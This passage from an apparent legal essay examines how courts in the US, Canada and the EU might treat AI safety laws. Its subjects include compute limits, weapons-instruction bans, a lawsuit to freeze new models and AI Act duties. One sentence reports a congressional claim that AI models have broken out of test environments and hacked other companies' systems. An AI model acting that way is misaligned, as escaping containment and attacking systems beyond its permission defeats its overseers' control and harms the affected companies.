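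The government could reply that it singles out these companies because of what their models can do, and courts accept special treatment that reflects a speaker's special characteristics. Minnesota had no such reason for singling out large newspapers, since their ink is no more dangerous than small newspapers' ink.

A limit on capabilities is harder to classify than a limit on computing power. If CAISI slowed progress in hacking, it would be regulating what a machine does. If it slowed progress in chemistry, a developer could argue that the government was trying to stop people from learning something, which is when Jane Bambauer thinks the First Amendment should apply. A requirement for human oversight of AI research may be the easiest to defend, because research that runs without people expresses the fewest human choices and so, under Justice Barrett's approach in *Moody*, would be the least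 likely to count as anyone's speech.

### Proving a disaster that has not happened

Courts disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts speech to prevent future harm. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, California told the US Supreme Court that its legislature could rely on a reasonable prediction that violent video games hurt children, without proof that they do. The Court replied that such predictions are enough only under intermediate scrutiny, and that under strict scrutiny the state "bears the risk of uncertainty". If strict scrutiny required proof that AI had already caused a catastrophe, no legislature could satisfy it when trying to prevent the first one.

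The Supreme Court was much more willing to accept a prediction in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and upheld the law because China might collect data on 170 million American users. The government needed only a reasonable inference based on substantial evidence, not proof that China had already collected the data.

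*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is the most useful precedent for a law that restricts what people may teach. A human rights group wanted to train the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the US government classes as a terrorist organisation, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. Federal law forbade giving such groups training or expert advice. The Supreme Court agreed that the law restricted speech because of its content and applied demanding scrutiny, but upheld it by six votes to three. It accepted the government's prediction that even peaceful training would free up resources for violence and lend the group legitimacy. It said the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" in matters of national security.

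*TikTok* is the relevant precedent for compute limits if courts apply intermediate scrutiny to them at all. For a ban on particular outputs, courts would have to choose between *Brown*, where the Court required proof of harm, and *Humanitarian Law Project*, where it accepted the government's prediction of harm. *Humanitarian Law Project* fits catastrophic risks better. California could have studied children who played violent games, but it would be strange to require proof of an engineered pandemic before allowing a law to prevent one. However, the Court in *Humanitarian Law Project* was deferring to Congress and the president on foreign affairs. California cannot claim the same expertise, so an identical ban might survive as a federal law and fail as a state one.

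The Kurdish group had also already killed people, so the prediction was only about what would help it. AI laws need similar evidence. For biological weapons, it could come from experiments comparing people who use a model with people who use a search engine. For loss of control, Congress can point to incidents. Representative Sara Jacobs says AI models have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Those incidents support limits on autonomous hacking better than they support a ban on superintelligence.

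Milder laws can therefore produce the evidence needed to justify stricter ones. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own. If systems began doing this quickly, Congress could defend a limit with measurements instead of forecasts. Courts should still look for such evidence when officials cite national security, since Judge Lin found that the government had used a supposed security risk to punish Anthropic for criticism.

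### Instructions for weapons

An older case suggests how courts might treat a model that explains how to build a weapon. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article on how hydrogen bombs work, which he had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The judge thought the article could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, and he barred publication under the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically allowed such orders. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order.

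*Progressive* supports a narrow restriction on technical information that could cause mass deaths, though it is only one trial judge's decision. It also shows how little an order achieves once the information is public. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) partly addresses this, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The definition would still cover a model that, like Morland, assembled scattered facts into a design nobody had published.

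A hired killer followed many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, when he murdered three people. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, and in *Rice v. Paladin* (1997) the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not protect it from a claim for aiding murder. The Constitution protects abstract arguments for breaking the law, but detailed instructions for a crime can be part of that crime.

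The publisher in *Rice* had conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that it intended to help criminals. An ordinary AI developer would never concede this and could point to its filters as evidence against it. *Rice* is therefore useful against somebody who sells a model as a tool for poisoners, but much less useful against the developer of a general chatbot that a user has tricked. Similarly, a 1999 US federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction only if the teacher intends the lesson to help with a violent crime or knows that the student plans one.

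To cover general chatbots, a legislature could require reasonable safeguards against giving detailed help with weapons that isn't already public. Strict liability would raise the same problem of fault that Minnesota faces with fake nudes. If outputs are speech, a safeguards law would be content-based, but it has perhaps the best chance of any such law of surviving strict scrutiny. *Humanitarian Law Project* again supports the law, because the statute in that case covered specialised knowledge, not general knowledge. The strongest challenge would again be that developers will block legitimate research, though Congress could reduce that problem by letting them give verified researchers fuller answers.

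### A lawsuit to stop new models

Without waiting for legislation, online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

The companies could raise the First Amendment as a defence, as defendants in private lawsuits can. That defence would fail if the judge saw training as conduct. If the judge instead saw it as preparation for speech, a freeze on every new model would be very broad, since it would stop a better translation system as well as a dangerous model.

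The groups also lack a statute that authorises a freeze. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and several justices stressed that Congress had not authorised such orders. In *Progressive*, a statute did authorise one, and the judge relied partly on that difference. The Supreme Court's deference in *TikTok* and *Humanitarian Law Project* also depended on Congress having made a prediction, whereas here the judge would have to make one after hearing experts who disagree.

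In a federal court, the groups would first have to show standing. The Supreme Court has dismissed claims based on a speculative chain of future events, as in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a challenge to government surveillance. An order about a particular model that had already caused harm would be easier to obtain in every respect.

### Tobacco warnings and Canadian law

Canada's main cases on compelled warnings concern cigarettes. Parliament banned nearly all tobacco advertising in 1988 and required health warnings on packets. In *RJR-MacDonald v. Canada* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down both rules by five votes to four. The government had not shown that a partial advertising ban would fail, and it had refused to disclose its own study of the alternatives. It also had not explained why the warnings had to appear without naming the government as their author.

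Parliament tried again with a narrower advertising ban and warnings that named their source. The manufacturers objected that the warnings now took up half of the packet's main sides. In *Canada v. JTI-Macdonald* (2007), the Court unanimously upheld the new rules. It accepted that large warnings restrict a company's expression, but found the restriction justified by the importance of informing smokers.

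If Canada copied SB 53, the government should be able to justify the law under section 1 because developers would describe their policies in their own words. A mandatory warning that a model could help build weapons would restrict expression more, but *JTI-Macdonald* suggests that it would survive if it were attributed to the government and the government had evidence for it. Confidential incident reports and audits restrict expression less than either, so they should be easier to justify.

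The Court's approach to evidence falls between those in *Brown* and *Humanitarian Law Project*. In *RJR-MacDonald*, the majority accepted logic and common sense in place of scientific proof that advertising makes people smoke, but it expected the government to explain its choice. The US government would struggle to meet that requirement, because the White House had not published its voluntary framework for testing AI models weeks after finalising it in August (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A Canadian government that kept its tests secret might have trouble showing why a milder rule would not work.

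To justify a licensing requirement, the government would have to explain why it could not wait and withdraw a dangerous model later. This is easiest to explain for published weights, which cannot be recalled. A ban on weapons instructions would automatically infringe section 2(b), but a narrow ban should be justifiable. A cap on computing power would restrict expression only in its effect, if at all, so a developer challenging it would first have to show that training promotes a value such as truth-seeking.

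### Europe's AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template requires more than California does. A large developer that scraped the web must list the top 10 percent of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The Act doesn't require approval before release, but the Commission can later order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

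No court appears to have ruled on whether these duties restrict expression. If a developer challenged them, EU judges would apply the proportionality test in Article 52 of the Charter, probably alongside the freedom to conduct a business. They could look to *Philip Morris Brands* (2016), in which the EU's Court of Justice upheld a ban on certain promotional statements on cigarette packets, even true ones. The court accepted that the ban restricted the companies' expression but gave more weight to health. A factual list of websites restricts a developer much less than that ban restricted tobacco companies.

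European judges would also be less troubled by the lack of a past catastrophe. The EU's precautionary principle allows legislators to act on a serious risk before they know its full extent, and the court applied it to British beef during the BSE crisis of the 1990s. Legislators still need a scientific basis, and the measure must be proportionate.

A developer's best argument is that the AI Act defines systemic risk too broadly, since it includes foreseeable harm to "society as a whole". A cautious company might make its model avoid lawful but unpopular opinions. In the upload filter case that Poland lost in 2022, the court relied on safeguards for lawful content, and the AI Act has fewer of them for chatbot answers. The Commission can reply that developers choose their own precautions. The voluntary code of practice that most large developers follow also concentrates on four dangers: weapons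 of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation is mainly about persuading people with words, so a court would need to examine it most closely.

xAI signed the part of that code on safety but not the parts on transparency and copyright. The AI Act still requires it to publish a training summary for any new model it offers in Europe. That could weaken its case in California, since a list of websites it has published for Europeans can hardly remain a trade secret from Americans.
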